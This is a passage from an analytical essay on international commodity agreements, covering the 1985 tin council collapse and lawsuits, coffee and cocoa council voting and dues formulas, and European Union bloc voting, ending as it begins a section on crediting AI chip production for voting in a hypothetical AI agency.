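### What members knew

The treaty entitled the council to any information about the buffer stock that it considered necessary. In practice, members received edited reports every quarter, months late, because officials interpreted the treaty's confidentiality rules strictly. The officials had some reason for caution, since a government that knew the manager's position could have told traders. In 1983 Britain and the European Community tried to obtain fuller reports, but the members could not agree on a change.

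The published figures left out the special borrows. Rogers suspects that some delegates did not understand the manager's trading well enough to see how large the commitments were, and so could not have explained them to their governments.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the members' conduct in 1985. The Bank of England had been worried since at least February 1984, when one of its officials told the exchange not to assume that any government would provide more money. The Bank passed its concerns to the British trade department, which represented Britain on the council. In May 1985 the executive chairman warned every member in writing that the market might collapse and leave debts larger than the value of the tin, and that members would have to pay the difference. In the five months they had to act, the members neither provided money nor lowered the floor price.

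In June the trade department told the exchange that a British guarantee was unlikely. The exchange did not warn its brokers, because it believed it had no power to do so, and nobody officially warned the banks. A House of Commons committee later described the council as "totally out of control".

### Weighing the causes

The tin council lacked both the realistic price and the control over production that Prest thought essential. By Mallory's figures, the members' share of world production fell from 74 per cent in 1980 to 52 per cent in 1984. No voting formula could have kept the price up indefinitely under those conditions.

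Currency movements explain when the collapse happened better than why it happened. The economists Anderson and Gilbert, whom Rogers cites, thought the price floor might have survived if the dollar had kept rising against the pound. But a floor that depends on the dollar rising every year is bound to fail eventually.

The United States sold about 13,000 tonnes of tin from its stockpile from 1981 to 1983, which added to the surplus that the manager was buying. It sold fewer than 400 tonnes a year in 1984 and 1985, so its sales had little effect in the final months.

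Weak supervision made the failure much more expensive. In 1958 the buffer stock also ran out of money, but it had no bank loans and still owned its tin, so it recovered. Rogers thought a less able manager would have failed sooner and left far smaller debts.

The voting rule contributed less to the collapse than the floor price and the borrowing did. It gave members who wanted to keep the floor an advantage over those who wanted to lower it, and this advantage mattered most between 1982 and early 1985. Requiring members to approve each further purchase by vote would probably have stopped the buying earlier, but it would also have brought forward the fall in price that most producers were trying to avoid.

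### Suing the council

A British order of 1972 made the council immune from most lawsuits in the United Kingdom, so creditors could sue it only in limited circumstances. There were two exceptions to the immunity. The council could waive it in a contract, and it had to honour the awards of arbitrators, who are private judges accepted by both sides. Standard Chartered Bank had a waiver in its loan agreement, and several brokers had arbitration clauses.

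Standard Chartered and the broker Maclaine Watson were the first creditors to reach the council's few free assets. In April 1986 Standard Chartered settled for 874 tonnes of tin and £1.2 million, and Maclaine Watson took 910 tonnes. Nothing was left for the other banks. Another broker, J.H. Rayner, won an award of £16.2 million that June, but the council had almost no money to pay it.

Some creditors tried to recover money from the member governments through the council. They asked the High Court to wind up the council like an insolvent company, so that a liquidator could demand contributions from members. The judge refused because the council was not an English company. Maclaine Watson then asked for a receiver to pursue any claim the council had to money from its members. The court refused that too, because it would have had to interpret a treaty that Parliament had never made part of English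 law.

### Suing the members

The creditors' remaining option was to sue the governments directly. The Court of Appeal heard 23 days of argument in early 1988 and rejected the claims by two judges to one in *J.H. Rayner (Mincing Lane) Ltd. v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988). Lord Justice Nourse dissented and would have held the members liable, reasoning that an organisation can be legally separate from its members without releasing them from its debts. All three judges criticised the council's conduct and said its members had at least a moral duty to see the creditors paid.

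The creditors appealed. On 26 October 1989 the House of Lords, in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989), dismissed all the appeals. Lord Templeman answered four arguments for making the members pay:

| The creditors' argument | Lord Templeman's answer |
|---|---|
| The council was only a name under which 23 states and the Community traded | The 1972 order gave it the legal capacities of a company, so it was a separate legal person |
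| Members of such a body share its debts unless it is formally incorporated | In English law only the parties to a contract are liable on it, and the members were not parties |
| International law makes states liable unless their treaty says otherwise | No convincing evidence of such a rule existed, and an English court could not enforce it anyway |
| The council signed contracts as the members' agent | The order let it contract for itself |

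He also said that if the creditors won, they would all collect the full amount from the British government, which was within easy reach of a British court. Britain would then have to ask the other members for their shares. Some states might offer one twenty-third each, others the percentage they had contributed to the buffer stock, and some nothing. The treaty specified how to divide the council's remaining assets and the money it owed its staff, but not how to divide a trading loss.

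The ruling surprised the bankers less than some of them claimed. Mallory points out that the banks had required tin worth 125 per cent of their loans as security, which lenders do not usually ask of rich governments. When the council failed, the banks' first demand was for government guarantees. Both facts suggest they knew they were lending to the council, not to its members.

### The settlement

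After the court victory, other lawsuits were still under way, and several governments wanted to end them. In talks earlier in 1989, creditors had claimed £513 million, governments had offered £150 million, and the creditors had lowered their demand to £182.5 million. In December 1989 Britain and Japan covered the difference by paying more than their proportionate shares, and the creditors that had sued the governments accepted £182.5 million, which Mallory put at about 40 per cent of their claims. No government admitted liability.

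Britain offered £30 million of this, or 16 per cent of the total, but held only about 6 per cent of the council's votes. Japan offered £40 million, or 22 per cent, and held about 16 per cent of the votes. As in the failed rescue, a government's willingness to pay depended more on its financial and diplomatic interests than on its place in the tin trade.

The Sixth Agreement had expired that June, and no seventh replaced it. By then the market had largely recovered. In April the price had been 93 per cent of its level just before the collapse, though it fell again later in the year. Tin trading had resumed in London on 1 June, this time in dollars.

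### Clauses against a second collapse

Treaty drafters responded by adding terms that the Sixth Agreement had lacked. A new clause in the rubber agreement capped each member's liability, both to the organisation and to outsiders, at its contributions. The 1986 cocoa treaty removed its council's general power to borrow. The 2022 coffee treaty and the 2026 cocoa treaty both bar their organisations from borrowing money and limit members' liability to the contributions that the treaty requires.

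A limit on liability would not have changed the result in London, where the creditors lost without one, but it might have made them more cautious beforehand. A bank that knows it can recover only what the organisation owns will lend less or refuse. The rubber council had trouble borrowing even before its treaty changed. McFadden reports that after the tin collapse banks became unwilling to accept its rubber as security for further loans.

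The ban on borrowing deals more directly with what went wrong, but on its own it would have covered only part of the tin council's debts. The council owed about two thirds of the £897 million to brokers, largely for tin that the manager had agreed to buy later. These forward purchases create debts but are not loans in the ordinary sense. To prevent the same losses, a treaty that still had a buffer stock would also need to limit forward purchases, and members would need reports recent enough to show when the manager had reached the limit.

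## Coffee and cocoa since 1989: votes without power over the market

The coffee council has had no export quotas since July 1989. Cocoa's controls formally remained until the 2001 treaty, which ended the production quotas, buffer stock rules and other price controls of the earlier agreements, according to Just Food's *International Cocoa Agreement enters into force*. Both councils still give exporters as a group and importers as a group 1,000 votes each, and divide most of them by trade. In practice, the votes now mainly affect how much each member owes the council, and a third of the coffee council's exporting members have stopped paying.

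### What the councils still decide

Much of the remaining work is collecting and publishing figures. In September 2026 the International Coffee Organization opened a public platform for data on prices, trade, production, consumption and stocks (Brown 2026, *ICO Puts Global Coffee Market Data in One Interactive Place*). The cocoa council approves a budget and a work programme, appoints an executive director and can change how the organisation calculates its reference price.

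It also decides what share of each country's cocoa exports counts as fine flavour. In April 2024 it set the figure at 100 per cent for Madagascar, 75 for Ecuador and 10 for Indonesia. These ratings no longer affect the right to vote, but governments care about them. When Madagascar signed the new cocoa treaty in August 2026, its prime minister pointed to the 100 per cent rating, according to Agence Afrique's *Madagascar signe l'Accord internationale sur le cacao 2026* (2026).

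If the price collapses, the cocoa council can only make recommendations, and under the 2026 treaty these must not shut out competition. Cocoa prices fell sharply before mid-2026. In the 1980s the buffer stock manager would have started buying cocoa. This time the producing countries sought regular talks with the chocolate industry, as *Les Producteurs de l’Organisation Internationale du Cacao (ICCO) en Conclave à Bruxelles* (2026) describes. Their working group met the European Cocoa Association in June and discussed a draft declaration and a draft resolution on farmers' incomes.

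The treaties do not explain why they keep such an elaborate voting formula for decisions like these. One likely reason is that the formula also divides the budget, so a government that wanted to change the distribution of votes would also have to argue for changing how costs are shared. Another is that the formula does little harm, because both councils must seek consensus before they vote.

The budget can't fully explain why votes depend on trade, because the coffee treaty that governments agreed on in 2022 separates dues from votes and still bases the votes on trade. Countries with large trade shares would presumably have resisted equal votes, and the others had little reason to fight them with so little at stake.

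### Brazil's 358 votes

The 2007 coffee agreement, which took effect in February 2011, uses the formula from the first section. Each member gets five basic votes, and the rest are divided in proportion to average trade over four calendar years. For 2025/26 those years were 2021 to 2024. The International Coffee Organization's *Distribution of votes for the calculation of contributions for coffee year 2025/26* (2025) starts with 42 exporting members and removes 14 whose membership the council had suspended because they were far behind on their dues.

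The 28 exporters that remained in good standing have 140 basic votes between them, which leaves 860 proportional votes. Brazil exported an average of 42.7 million bags a year, or 41.07 per cent of the 28 members' total:

**5 + 860 × 0.4107 = 358 votes**

With all 42 members, basic votes would have taken up 210 of the 1,000, and Brazil would have had 325.

| Exporter | Average exports (million bags) | Votes with all 42 members | Votes with 28 members | Bill for 2025/26 |
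|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.7 | 325 | 358 | £435,000 |
| Colombia | 11.8 | 94 | 103 | £125,000 |
| Vietnam | 11.1 | 89 | 97 | £118,000 |
| Indonesia | 6.9 | 57 | 62 | £75,000 |
| India | 6.7 | 55 | 60 | £73,000 |
| Honduras | 5.1 | 43 | 47 | £57,000 |
| Ethiopia | 4.5 | 39 | 43 | £52,000 |
| Peru | 3.7 | 33 | 36 | £44,000 |
| Mexico | 3.0 | 27 | 30 | £36,000 |
| Nicaragua | 2.4 | 23 | 25 | £30,000 |
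| 18 other members | 5.9 | 134 | 139 | £169,000 |
| 14 suspended members | 1.4 | 79 | 0 | None |

The first column of votes adds up to 998 because of rounding. The bills come from a list of unpaid dues in the International Coffee Organization's *Redistribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2025/26* (2026). Gabon, with five votes, owed £6,080 for the year, and India, with 60, owed £72,960. Both amounts equal £1,216 a vote, which implies total dues of about £2.4 million from all members.

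The suspended countries accounted for 1.3 per cent of exports but almost 8 per cent of the exporters' votes, nearly all of them basic votes. Their suspension raised Brazil's votes from 325 to 358, enough for Brazil to block the two-thirds quorum in the 2022 treaty text by not attending. The quorum requires 667 exporter votes, and the suspension reduced the votes held by exporters other than Brazil from 675 to 642.

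### Members that stopped paying

The coffee organisation has two penalties for unpaid dues. A member that is six months late loses its votes but still has to pay. Under a council resolution on "persistent arrears", the organisation suspends a member that falls much further behind and stops charging it dues.

In March 2026 the 14 suspended exporters owed about £423,000 from earlier years and nothing for 2025/26. The other members had taken over their share of the budget, roughly £96,000 a year. Brazil alone was paying about £40,000 more than it would have if all 42 exporters had been in good standing.

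Basic votes help explain why small exporters fall behind on their dues. A member's five basic votes cost £6,080 a year, however little coffee it sells. Liberia exported an average of 163 bags a year, so full membership would cost it about £37 a bag, compared with about a penny a bag for Brazil. Liberia also owes £78,840, nearly thirteen years' dues at the current rate. It would have to pay that debt to recover its five votes out of 1,000, and may well decide that they are not worth the money.

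A small debt can trigger the milder penalty. The executive director may overlook a shortfall of up to £1,000, or 5 per cent of a member's contribution if that is more. Burundi owed £992 from earlier years and kept its six votes, but Tunisia owed £1,175 and lost its twelve for the March 2026 session. Russia, which owed £115,679 from earlier years, lost 83. The 95 votes lost by Tunisia and Russia went to Japan, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway. The European Union received none because it already had the most votes the treaty allows. Japan's votes rose from 99 to 139. The four importers' contributions did not change, and Russia and Tunisia still had to pay theirs.

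Cocoa's rules on unpaid dues are stricter at first. Under the 2026 treaty, a member that hasn't paid can lose its vote about three months into the financial year. The organisation still charges that member, and calculates everyone's dues as if no member had lost its votes. Once a member has gone two years without paying, the council must consider whether to end its rights and may also stop charging it.

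### Leaving and coming back

The United States left the coffee organisation in 1993, rejoined in 2005 and left again in 2018. It is not among the seven importing members on the 2025/26 list. When the UN General Assembly later recognised 1 October as International Coffee Day, the United States cast the only vote against (Brown, 2026, *Today is the First Official UN International Coffee Day*).

Under the 2007 treaty, importers and exporters each hold half of the votes and therefore pay half of the budget, whichever countries belong to each side. When a large importer leaves, the other importers pay more and the exporters pay the same. If the United States rejoined with imports of 28 million bags a year and the budget stayed the same, the other importers would pay less and the exporters' contributions would not change.

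| Importer | Votes in 2025/26 | Votes if the United States rejoined | Change in annual bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 178 | +£216,000 |
| Japan | 99 | 49 | −£61,000 |
| Russia | 83 | 42 | −£50,000 |
| United Kingdom | 71 | 36 | −£43,000 |
| Switzerland | 54 | 28 | −£32,000 |

If the United States were a member, Japan would have half as many votes and pay half as much. The European Union would lose only about 17 votes, because the treaty's limit already keeps its total well below what its imports would earn. The absence of the United States therefore costs the smaller importers most. They get more votes in return, but the European Union has so many that the extra votes rarely help them.

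Exporters have left too. In March 2026 four former members, Uganda, Guinea, the Dominican Republic and the Republic of the Congo, owed a total of £217,103 in unpaid dues. Uganda is by far the largest coffee exporter of the four. If it returned, its exports of about six million bags a year would give it roughly 52 votes, more than Ethiopia or Honduras, and it would pay about £63,000. The other exporters' combined votes and dues would fall by the same amounts.

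### The coffee treaty of 2022

The 2022 treaty would end this link between votes and dues. Members would instead pay according to their combined imports and exports, measured half by volume and half by value. If a large importer left, exporters would cover part of its dues.

Each member would pay at least 0.25 per cent of the budget. This equals the share for five votes out of 2,000, so the smallest members' bills would not change. Importers would probably pay more than half of the total. In the 2025/26 figures, the 28 exporters ship 104 million bags a year and the importers bring in 127 million, and the importers' re-exports would also count. The new rule would also charge some countries for trade that earns them no votes. The Philippines, for example, is listed as an exporter, with average shipments of only 3,262 bags, but its large coffee imports would add to its bill without adding to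 its votes.

Exporters' votes would still depend on their exports and importers' votes on their imports, but value would count for half of the calculation. Colombia and Vietnam export almost the same volume, but Colombia's coffee is mostly the more expensive arabica. In a hypothetical case where Colombia had 14 per cent of the exporters' earnings and Vietnam 8 per cent, Colombia would rise from 103 votes to 114 and Vietnam would fall from 97 to 86.

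The text is less clear about how to count a vote. Article 2(9) defines a distributed majority as 70 per cent or more of "the votes of exporting Members present and voting", with the same test for importers. Article 15(1), which governs decisions, asks for "70 percent or more of exporting Members" and does not mention their votes. With 28 exporters all present and voting, the two readings give opposite results:

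| | Counting votes | Counting members |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to pass among exporters | 700 of 1,000 votes | 20 of 28 members |
| Only Brazil opposes | Fails | Passes |
| Only the nine smallest exporters oppose | Passes | Fails |

Those nine exporters have 48 votes between them. Article 15(1) is better read as counting votes, because it uses the term defined in article 2(9). Where the drafters wanted a head count, they wrote one, as in the quorum rule, which refers to "the number of exporting and importing Members". A head count would also leave the detailed rules on votes with very little effect. Still, a group of small exporters that wanted to stop a proposal could rely on some of the wording.

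The question has had no practical consequences yet, because the treaty appears not to be in force. Switzerland was the first country to ratify it, in May 2023 (Ralph 2023, *Switzerland becomes first country to ratify ICA 2022*), and other governments were slow to follow. The International Coffee Organization's *Procedures for membership of the International Coffee Agreement 2022* gives a ratification deadline of July 2025 and an extension of the 2007 agreement to 1 February 2026. In March 2026 the council was still dividing votes under the 2007 rules.

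By 24 March, eight exporters had completed the procedures, including India, Mexico and Côte d'Ivoire but not Brazil or Colombia, according to the International Coffee Organization (2026). Cuba had ratified while its membership was suspended for unpaid dues, and its share of the votes counted towards bringing the treaty into force.

The European Union mattered far more, because the other importers hold only about a third of their side's votes. Its Council decided on 24 February 2026 to sign (Council of the European Union, *Decisione (UE) 2026/1172 del Consiglio*, 2026), and the EU signed on 21 July (International Coffee Organization, *European Union*, 2026). Signing does not complete ratification, so the older treaty's link between votes and dues may last for some time.

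### Côte d'Ivoire's cap and Ghana's missing tonnes

The 2026 cocoa treaty keeps dues tied to votes, so its vote list also determines how much each member pays. Côte d'Ivoire has 47 per cent of the exporting members' net exports. With 23 members and 115 basic votes, the formula would give it about 418 votes. The treaty caps it at 400, which lowers its dues by a little under 1 per cent of the budget.

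Ghana's 169 votes in Annex D, the treaty's list for October 2025, are harder to explain. The formula gives Ghana only about 144 when applied to each country's exports for 2021/22 to 2023/24, which another annex lists.

The list does not give the years it is based on, but the other exporters' votes help identify them. The next table compares the listed votes with votes calculated from the full three years and from 2021/22 alone.

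| Exporter | Votes in Annex D | From 2021/22–2023/24 | From 2021/22 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 169 | 144 | 178 |
| Ecuador | 95 | 98 | 88 |
| Nigeria | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| Cameroon | 64 | 69 | 72 |
| Indonesia | 27 | 23 | 27 |
| Guinea | 14 | 18 | 13 |

Ghana's exports fell by 31 per cent over these three years, and it has more votes than the recent figures would give it, while Nigeria and Guinea, whose exports grew strongly, have fewer. Calculating votes from an older average of exports would produce this pattern.

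The most likely period is 2020/21 to 2022/23, one year earlier than the period covered by the export annex. Exports from only the last two of those years would give Ghana 161 votes. Ghana harvested a record crop of more than a million tonnes in 2020/21, and exports of a little over 800,000 tonnes that year would raise its total to 169. The treaty does not list exports for 2020/21, so this period is an inference, though it also fits the other countries.

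The difference would rarely change a decision, since Côte d'Ivoire can block a two-thirds majority by itself and Ghana cannot with either figure. But 25 votes correspond to 1.25 per cent of the budget, so Ghana would be paying a contribution based on past harvests that were larger than its current ones.

### A treaty that started below its thresholds

The Council of the European Union recorded an extension of the previous cocoa agreement to 30 September 2026. Its successor could take effect definitively on 1 October if the governments that had ratified it included at least five exporting countries, together holding 80 per cent of listed exports, and importing countries with 60 per cent of listed imports. A provisional start on 1 July required the same percentages, but promises to apply the treaty counted towards them.

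Neither threshold was met. The International Cocoa Organization listed four participants: Togo, Nicaragua, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Madagascar signed on 27 August as the fifth. Together these countries account for about 48 per cent of listed exports, nearly all of it from Côte d'Ivoire, and none is an importing member.

The import threshold of 60 per cent would have been difficult to reach in any case, because the organisation's three importing members in 2025, the European Union, Russia and Switzerland, account for only 55 per cent of listed imports. The organisation would have needed a new importing member such as the United States, with 10.6 per cent, or would have had to count Malaysia, which imports 6 per cent but is an exporting member.

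As with the cocoa agreement of 1980 and the last tin agreement, the governments that had joined could still bring the treaty into force among themselves. *Cacao : l'Accord international de 2026 entre définitivement en vigueur le 1er octobre* (2026) reports that the council adopted a resolution in Abidjan on 15 September to do this from 1 October. The alternative was to let the old agreement lapse without a replacement.

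Applied literally, the vote formula works badly with so few members. If only the five countries had belonged on 1 October, Côte d'Ivoire would have had 400 votes and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with 1 per cent of listed exports, about 304. Nobody would have held the importers' 1,000 votes, so the council could not have passed anything that needs a majority among both exporters and importers. Other governments had promised to join, so the real position may have been better, but the treaty sets no minimum for a start of this kind.

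The agreement was "definitively" in force even though Côte d'Ivoire, the largest exporter and the organisation's host, had not yet ratified it. The Ivorian cabinet did not approve a bill asking parliament for permission to ratify until 25 November, according to Levalois (2026), in *Le Gouvernement ivoirien sollicite le feu vert du Parlement*.

The change of treaty has also led to a dispute, which the council has the power to settle, over the post of executive director. The new treaty limits an executive director to two five-year terms, but it also keeps the organisation's earlier decisions in effect unless they expire or the council changes them. KOACI's *Côte d'Ivoire : Gouvernance du cacao mondial, l'ICCO fragilisée par une controverse* (2026) reports that a network of anti-corruption journalists has questioned whether the present director may lawfully stay on, and has appealed to the Ivorian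 government.

The new treaty has no end date, so members will not have to negotiate a replacement every decade or so, as they did under earlier agreements. A member can leave with 90 days' notice. If a withdrawal takes membership below the 80 and 60 per cent thresholds, the council must hold a special session to review the situation. Membership was below both thresholds when the treaty began.

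## The European Union as a single voter

The European Union holds 666 of the importers' 1,000 votes in the coffee council, and held 947 of 1,000 in the cocoa council in October 2025. It accounts for more than four fifths of members' imports of each commodity, but only the coffee treaty caps its votes.

### Who could sign

The founding treaty of the European Economic Community, the Union's predecessor, gave the Community control of its members' trade policy. The Commission, the Community's executive, argued that commodity agreements were trade policy, so the Community should sign them in place of its member states. The Council, where the member governments meet, replied that the agreements also involved development and general economic policy, and that governments might have to pay for buffer stocks.

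The dispute reached the European Court of Justice during talks on a natural rubber agreement with a buffer stock. In *Draft International Agreement on Natural Rubber Case (Opinion 1/78)* (1979), the Court held that the agreement fell under trade policy, but that the Community alone could join only if its budget financed the buffer stock. If the member states paid, they could join too. Governments had not yet settled the financing, so the Court allowed the states to take part.

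That reasoning left room for a new argument over every agreement. In 1981 the Commission and the Council set the legal question aside in a working arrangement known as PROBA 20. The Community and its member states would participate jointly in commodity agreements, agree on a common position beforehand and send one delegation with one spokesman.

Once the buffer stocks had gone, member states could no longer use their expense to justify separate membership. The *Council Decision of 18 November 2002* (2002) concluded the 2001 cocoa agreement under the Community's trade powers. When the Council of the European Union authorised the signing of the 2010 cocoa agreement, it stated that the treaty's aims "fall under the common commercial policy".

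### Two ways to count a bloc's votes

The older method calculates each member state's votes separately, and the bloc casts the total. The 1980 cocoa treaty, reproduced in the Irish Treaty Series' *International Cocoa Agreement* (2007), used this method. The newer method, used in the 2007 coffee agreement, treats the bloc as one member and calculates its votes from its combined trade.

The choice between a single membership and 27 separate ones affects basic votes first. Twenty-seven states with five basic votes each start with 135, compared with five for a single member. With ten basic votes each, as consumers have under the timber agreement, the 27 states would start with 270 before receiving any votes for their imports.

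Treating a bloc as a single member also changes how a vote cap applies. The cap then limits the bloc's total vote, whereas a bloc that adds up its states' votes is capped state by state, and each state may be well below the limit. The next table applies both methods to the coffee figures for 2025/26, when the Union had 81.88 per cent of members' imports and there were six other importing members.

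| Method | Union's basic votes | Union's total | Other six importers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 states, votes added | 135 | 819 | 181 |
| One member, no cap | 5 | 795 | 205 |
| One member, capped below two thirds | 5 | 666 | 334 |

Most of the difference comes from the cap. Losing 130 basic votes reduces the Union's total by only 24, because it regains most of them through its share of imports.

### Coffee: held at 666

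With seven importing members, basic votes take up 35 of the 1,000, which leaves 965 to divide by imports:

**5 + 965 × 0.8188 = 795 votes**

No member may hold two thirds or more of its category's votes, so the Union is limited to 666, 129 fewer than it would otherwise have. The other six members share the remaining 334 votes, of which 30 are basic votes and 304 are divided in proportion to imports. Japan accounts for 30.9 per cent of the six countries' imports, so it gets 94 of the 304, plus its five basic votes.

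The last column below gives the provisional votes that the International Coffee Organization calculated for the March 2026 session, after Russia and Tunisia had lost theirs over unpaid dues.

| Importer | Share of imports | Votes without a cap | Votes with the cap | March 2026 session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 81.88% | 795 | 666 | 666 |
| Japan | 5.60% | 59 | 99 | 139 |
| Russia | 4.66% | 50 | 83 | 0 |
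| United Kingdom | 3.95% | 43 | 71 | 100 |
| Switzerland | 2.95% | 33 | 54 | 76 |
| Norway | 0.57% | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Tunisia | 0.40% | 9 | 12 | 0 |

The second column of figures adds up to 999 because of rounding. Under the cap, the Union gained no votes from the suspensions and Japan gained 40. Without it, the Union would have gained about 51 and Japan about three.

The cap also means that the Union would start to lose votes only if its share of members' imports fell below about 68.5 per cent. When the United Kingdom left the Union and became a separate member, the United Kingdom's votes therefore came from the other small importers. The Union and the United Kingdom now have 737 votes between them, 71 more than one capped member could hold.

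At about £1,216 a vote, the cap also saves the Union some £157,000 a year in dues, which the other six importers pay.

### Twenty-four million extra bags

According to the International Coffee Organization's *Redistribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2024/25* (2025), the Union imported an average of 80.1 million bags a year. The average in the following year's table is 104.3 million, 30 per cent more. The other six importers' combined average fell slightly, from 23.4 million bags to 23.1 million.

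Growth in trade can't explain the jump. Each figure is an average of four calendar years. The newer one covers 2021 to 2024, and by the same rule the older one covers 2020 to 2023, so they have three years in common. If the figures for those three years stayed the same, the whole increase must come from replacing 2020 with 2024:

**4 × (104.3 − 80.1) = about 97 million bags**

To account for the difference between the two figures, the Union would have had to import 97 million bags more in 2024 than in 2020, but all the exporting members together ship only about 105 million a year. The organisation must therefore have revised the earlier years, changed what it counted or made a mistake. The older figure is in whole thousands of bags and the newer one is exact to the bag, which suggests a different source or method, but the voting tables do not include an explanation.

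The Union's total almost certainly includes trade between EU countries. The International Coffee Organization describes the figures as imports "from all sources", and the Union's 104.3 million bags roughly equal the exporting members' sales to the whole world, including Japan and the United States. Exporters outside the agreement, such as Uganda, sell too little to explain so high a figure. Some coffee must be counted more than once, as it would be if a German company imported beans, roasted them and sold the coffee to Poland. The older figure probably included some of this trade too.

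So far the change has had almost no effect on votes. The Union had 666 votes and Japan had 99 in both years. The other importers together account for 23.1 million bags, so the Union needs only about 50 million to reach the cap. If the council counted only the coffee the Union imports from outside its borders, and this came to 45 million bags, the Union would have 643 votes and the other six importers would have 357 between them, up from 334.

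The figure would matter more for dues under the 2022 treaty, which bases half of each member's dues on trade volume. Excluding re-exports, the Union has about 39 per cent of members' total trade volume on the older figure and 45 per cent on the newer one. If the organisation used these statistics to set dues, the revision would raise the Union's share of the budget by about 3 percentage points.

### How cocoa's exemption entered the text

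The cocoa treaties reached the opposite result in a few steps.

| Text | How the bloc votes | Vote cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 treaty | Total of its member states' votes | 300, no exemption |
| 2001 treaty | Same, and the states may not also vote | 400, no exemption |
| Draft of January 2010 | Same, but also "as a single Member" | 400, bloc exempt |
| 2010 and 2026 treaties | Same as the draft | 400, bloc exempt |

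The 2001 text, published by the United Nations, gave the bloc its states' combined votes but also limited each member to 400. Because a bloc that joined was itself a member, the two rules could conflict. The exemption resolved this conflict in the bloc's favour.

The exemption appears in UNCTAD's *Preparation of a successor agreement to the International Cocoa Agreement, 2001* (2010), a draft that a working group of the cocoa council sent to the negotiating conference. The draft put disputed wording in brackets, for example in the definition of a sustainable cocoa economy, and noted whether producers or consumers wanted it. The exemption has no brackets, so negotiators had apparently accepted it by then, but the draft gives no reasons. The exemption is unchanged in the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 2010* (2010).

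One article of the 2026 treaty makes the Union a single member, but another keeps the older method of giving it the total of its states' votes. The 947 votes in UNCTAD's text are the sum of 27 national figures. Sixteen states have the minimum of five votes each, while the Netherlands has 243 and Germany 210. If the Union's votes were calculated as one member's, using the treaty's latest import averages, it would have about 943. The two methods give nearly the same result because the Union has 94 per cent of importing members' trade under both.

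Those averages also include trade inside the Union. The Union's total is the sum of its states' imports, so cocoa butter pressed in the Netherlands and sold to Germany counts twice. The treaty's definition of imports suggests that this internal trade should be excluded, since it covers only cocoa that enters a member's combined customs territory. But even if internal trade made up half the total, removing it would leave the Union with about 893 votes.

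### What a cap would do to cocoa

The best argument for the exemption is that the cocoa council has only two other importing members. The last two columns of this table show how the votes the Union would give up if it were capped would be divided, based on the latest import averages.

| Importer | Share of members' imports | Votes, October 2025 | With a cap of 666 | With a cap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
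| European Union | 94.3% | 947 | 666 | 400 |
| Russia | 3.1% | 34 | 185 | 333 |
| Switzerland | 2.5% | 19 | 149 | 267 |

If the ordinary cap of 400 votes applied, two countries with less than 6 per cent of the trade would have most of the importers' votes. They would also pay higher dues, which they might not welcome, because cocoa dues depend on votes. Russia's share of the whole budget would rise from 1.7 per cent to nearly 17 per cent.

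The exemption also covers any two or more members that join as a "Member group", on conditions the council agrees. Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana could try to use it. On the latest export figures, they would have about 555 of the exporters' votes as a group, compared with about 544 separately under the cap.

### Who can pass or block a decision

In the coffee council, the Union can block any decision on the importing side, and it can also prevent a quorum by staying away. It cannot pass a decision alone if everyone votes, because it is 34 votes short of the 2022 treaty's 70 per cent threshold. On the 2025/26 figures, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom or Switzerland could each supply those votes, so all four would have to oppose the Union to stop it.

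Abstentions weaken that limit, because the threshold applies only to members present and voting. If Switzerland abstained with its 54 votes, the Union's 666 votes would be 70.4 per cent of the remaining 946, enough to meet the threshold without a partner.

When consensus fails, cocoa decisions need two thirds of the votes cast by exporters and two thirds of those cast by importers, so the Union alone can pass or block any decision on the importers' side. The 2001 treaty still had the older cocoa rule against vetoes by a single member. The January 2010 draft dropped that rule, which strengthened the Union's veto, and introduced the exemption, which gave the Union more votes.

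Russia and Switzerland can't outvote the Union, but they may be able to obstruct it by staying away from votes. A two-thirds vote is valid only if a majority of importing members are present, and the Union alone is not a majority if it counts as one member of three. A boycott would not stop a decision on which everyone present agreed, but it could prevent the council from overruling an exporter that objected.

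Counting members as well as votes also protects the two countries when the treaty is amended. Under UNCTAD's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2010, as amended, 2022* (2023), an amendment needed acceptance by three quarters of the importing members, holding 85 per cent of the importers' votes. With only three importing members, all of them had to accept. The 2026 treaty lowers both thresholds to half, so the Union needs only one of the other two to accept an amendment.

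### One position for 27 governments

Voting as a single member suits a bloc with a common trade policy. Member states can no longer set their own tariffs, and 27 separate delegations could not carry out a trade policy decision that the Union opposed. Counting the Union as one member also stops it from gaining basic votes whenever it admits a small country.

Voting as a single member delays decisions and hides disagreement within the Union. The cocoa council approved its amendments to the 2010 agreement in September 2022, but the European Parliament did not consent to them until April 2026, by 601 votes to 13, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *International Cocoa Agreement* (2026). The amended agreement was due to expire in September 2026. The Union had 929 importer votes in the 2021 list, so an amendment that needed 85 per cent could not take effect without it.

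Member states sometimes disagree. In January 1978, when they still voted separately in the tin council, West Germany opposed a higher price range and the United Kingdom did not. A single voter would have had to cast both countries' votes the same way.

Trade shares also stop mattering when the Union's governments decide how it will vote. The Netherlands and Belgium, which have large cocoa-processing industries, account for 340 of the importers' votes on the 2025 list. The Union casts these votes, but if the two countries cast them separately, they could together block a two-thirds decision. Within the Union, governments normally settle such positions by a majority based on the number of states and their populations. The two countries have about 7 per cent of the Union's population and far too little weight to block a position.

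## Measuring semiconductor output for voting purposes

Coffee has one country of origin, the country where it was grown. An advanced AI chip usually passes through three or four countries before anyone can use it, and each has some claim to have produced it. If an international AI agency based votes on semiconductor output, its founders would have to decide which of those countries to credit.

### The making of a Blackwell chip

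Nvidia, an American company, designs and sells Blackwell, its main AI chip in mid-2026, but relies on other firms to make it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, etches the circuits onto silicon wafers, mostly in Taiwan, and cuts the wafers into small pieces called dies. TSMC needs lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds. The most expensive component is high-bandwidth memory, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of this memory. TSMC joins the memory and the dies in one package, and another company installs the finished chips in servers, perhaps in Mexico.

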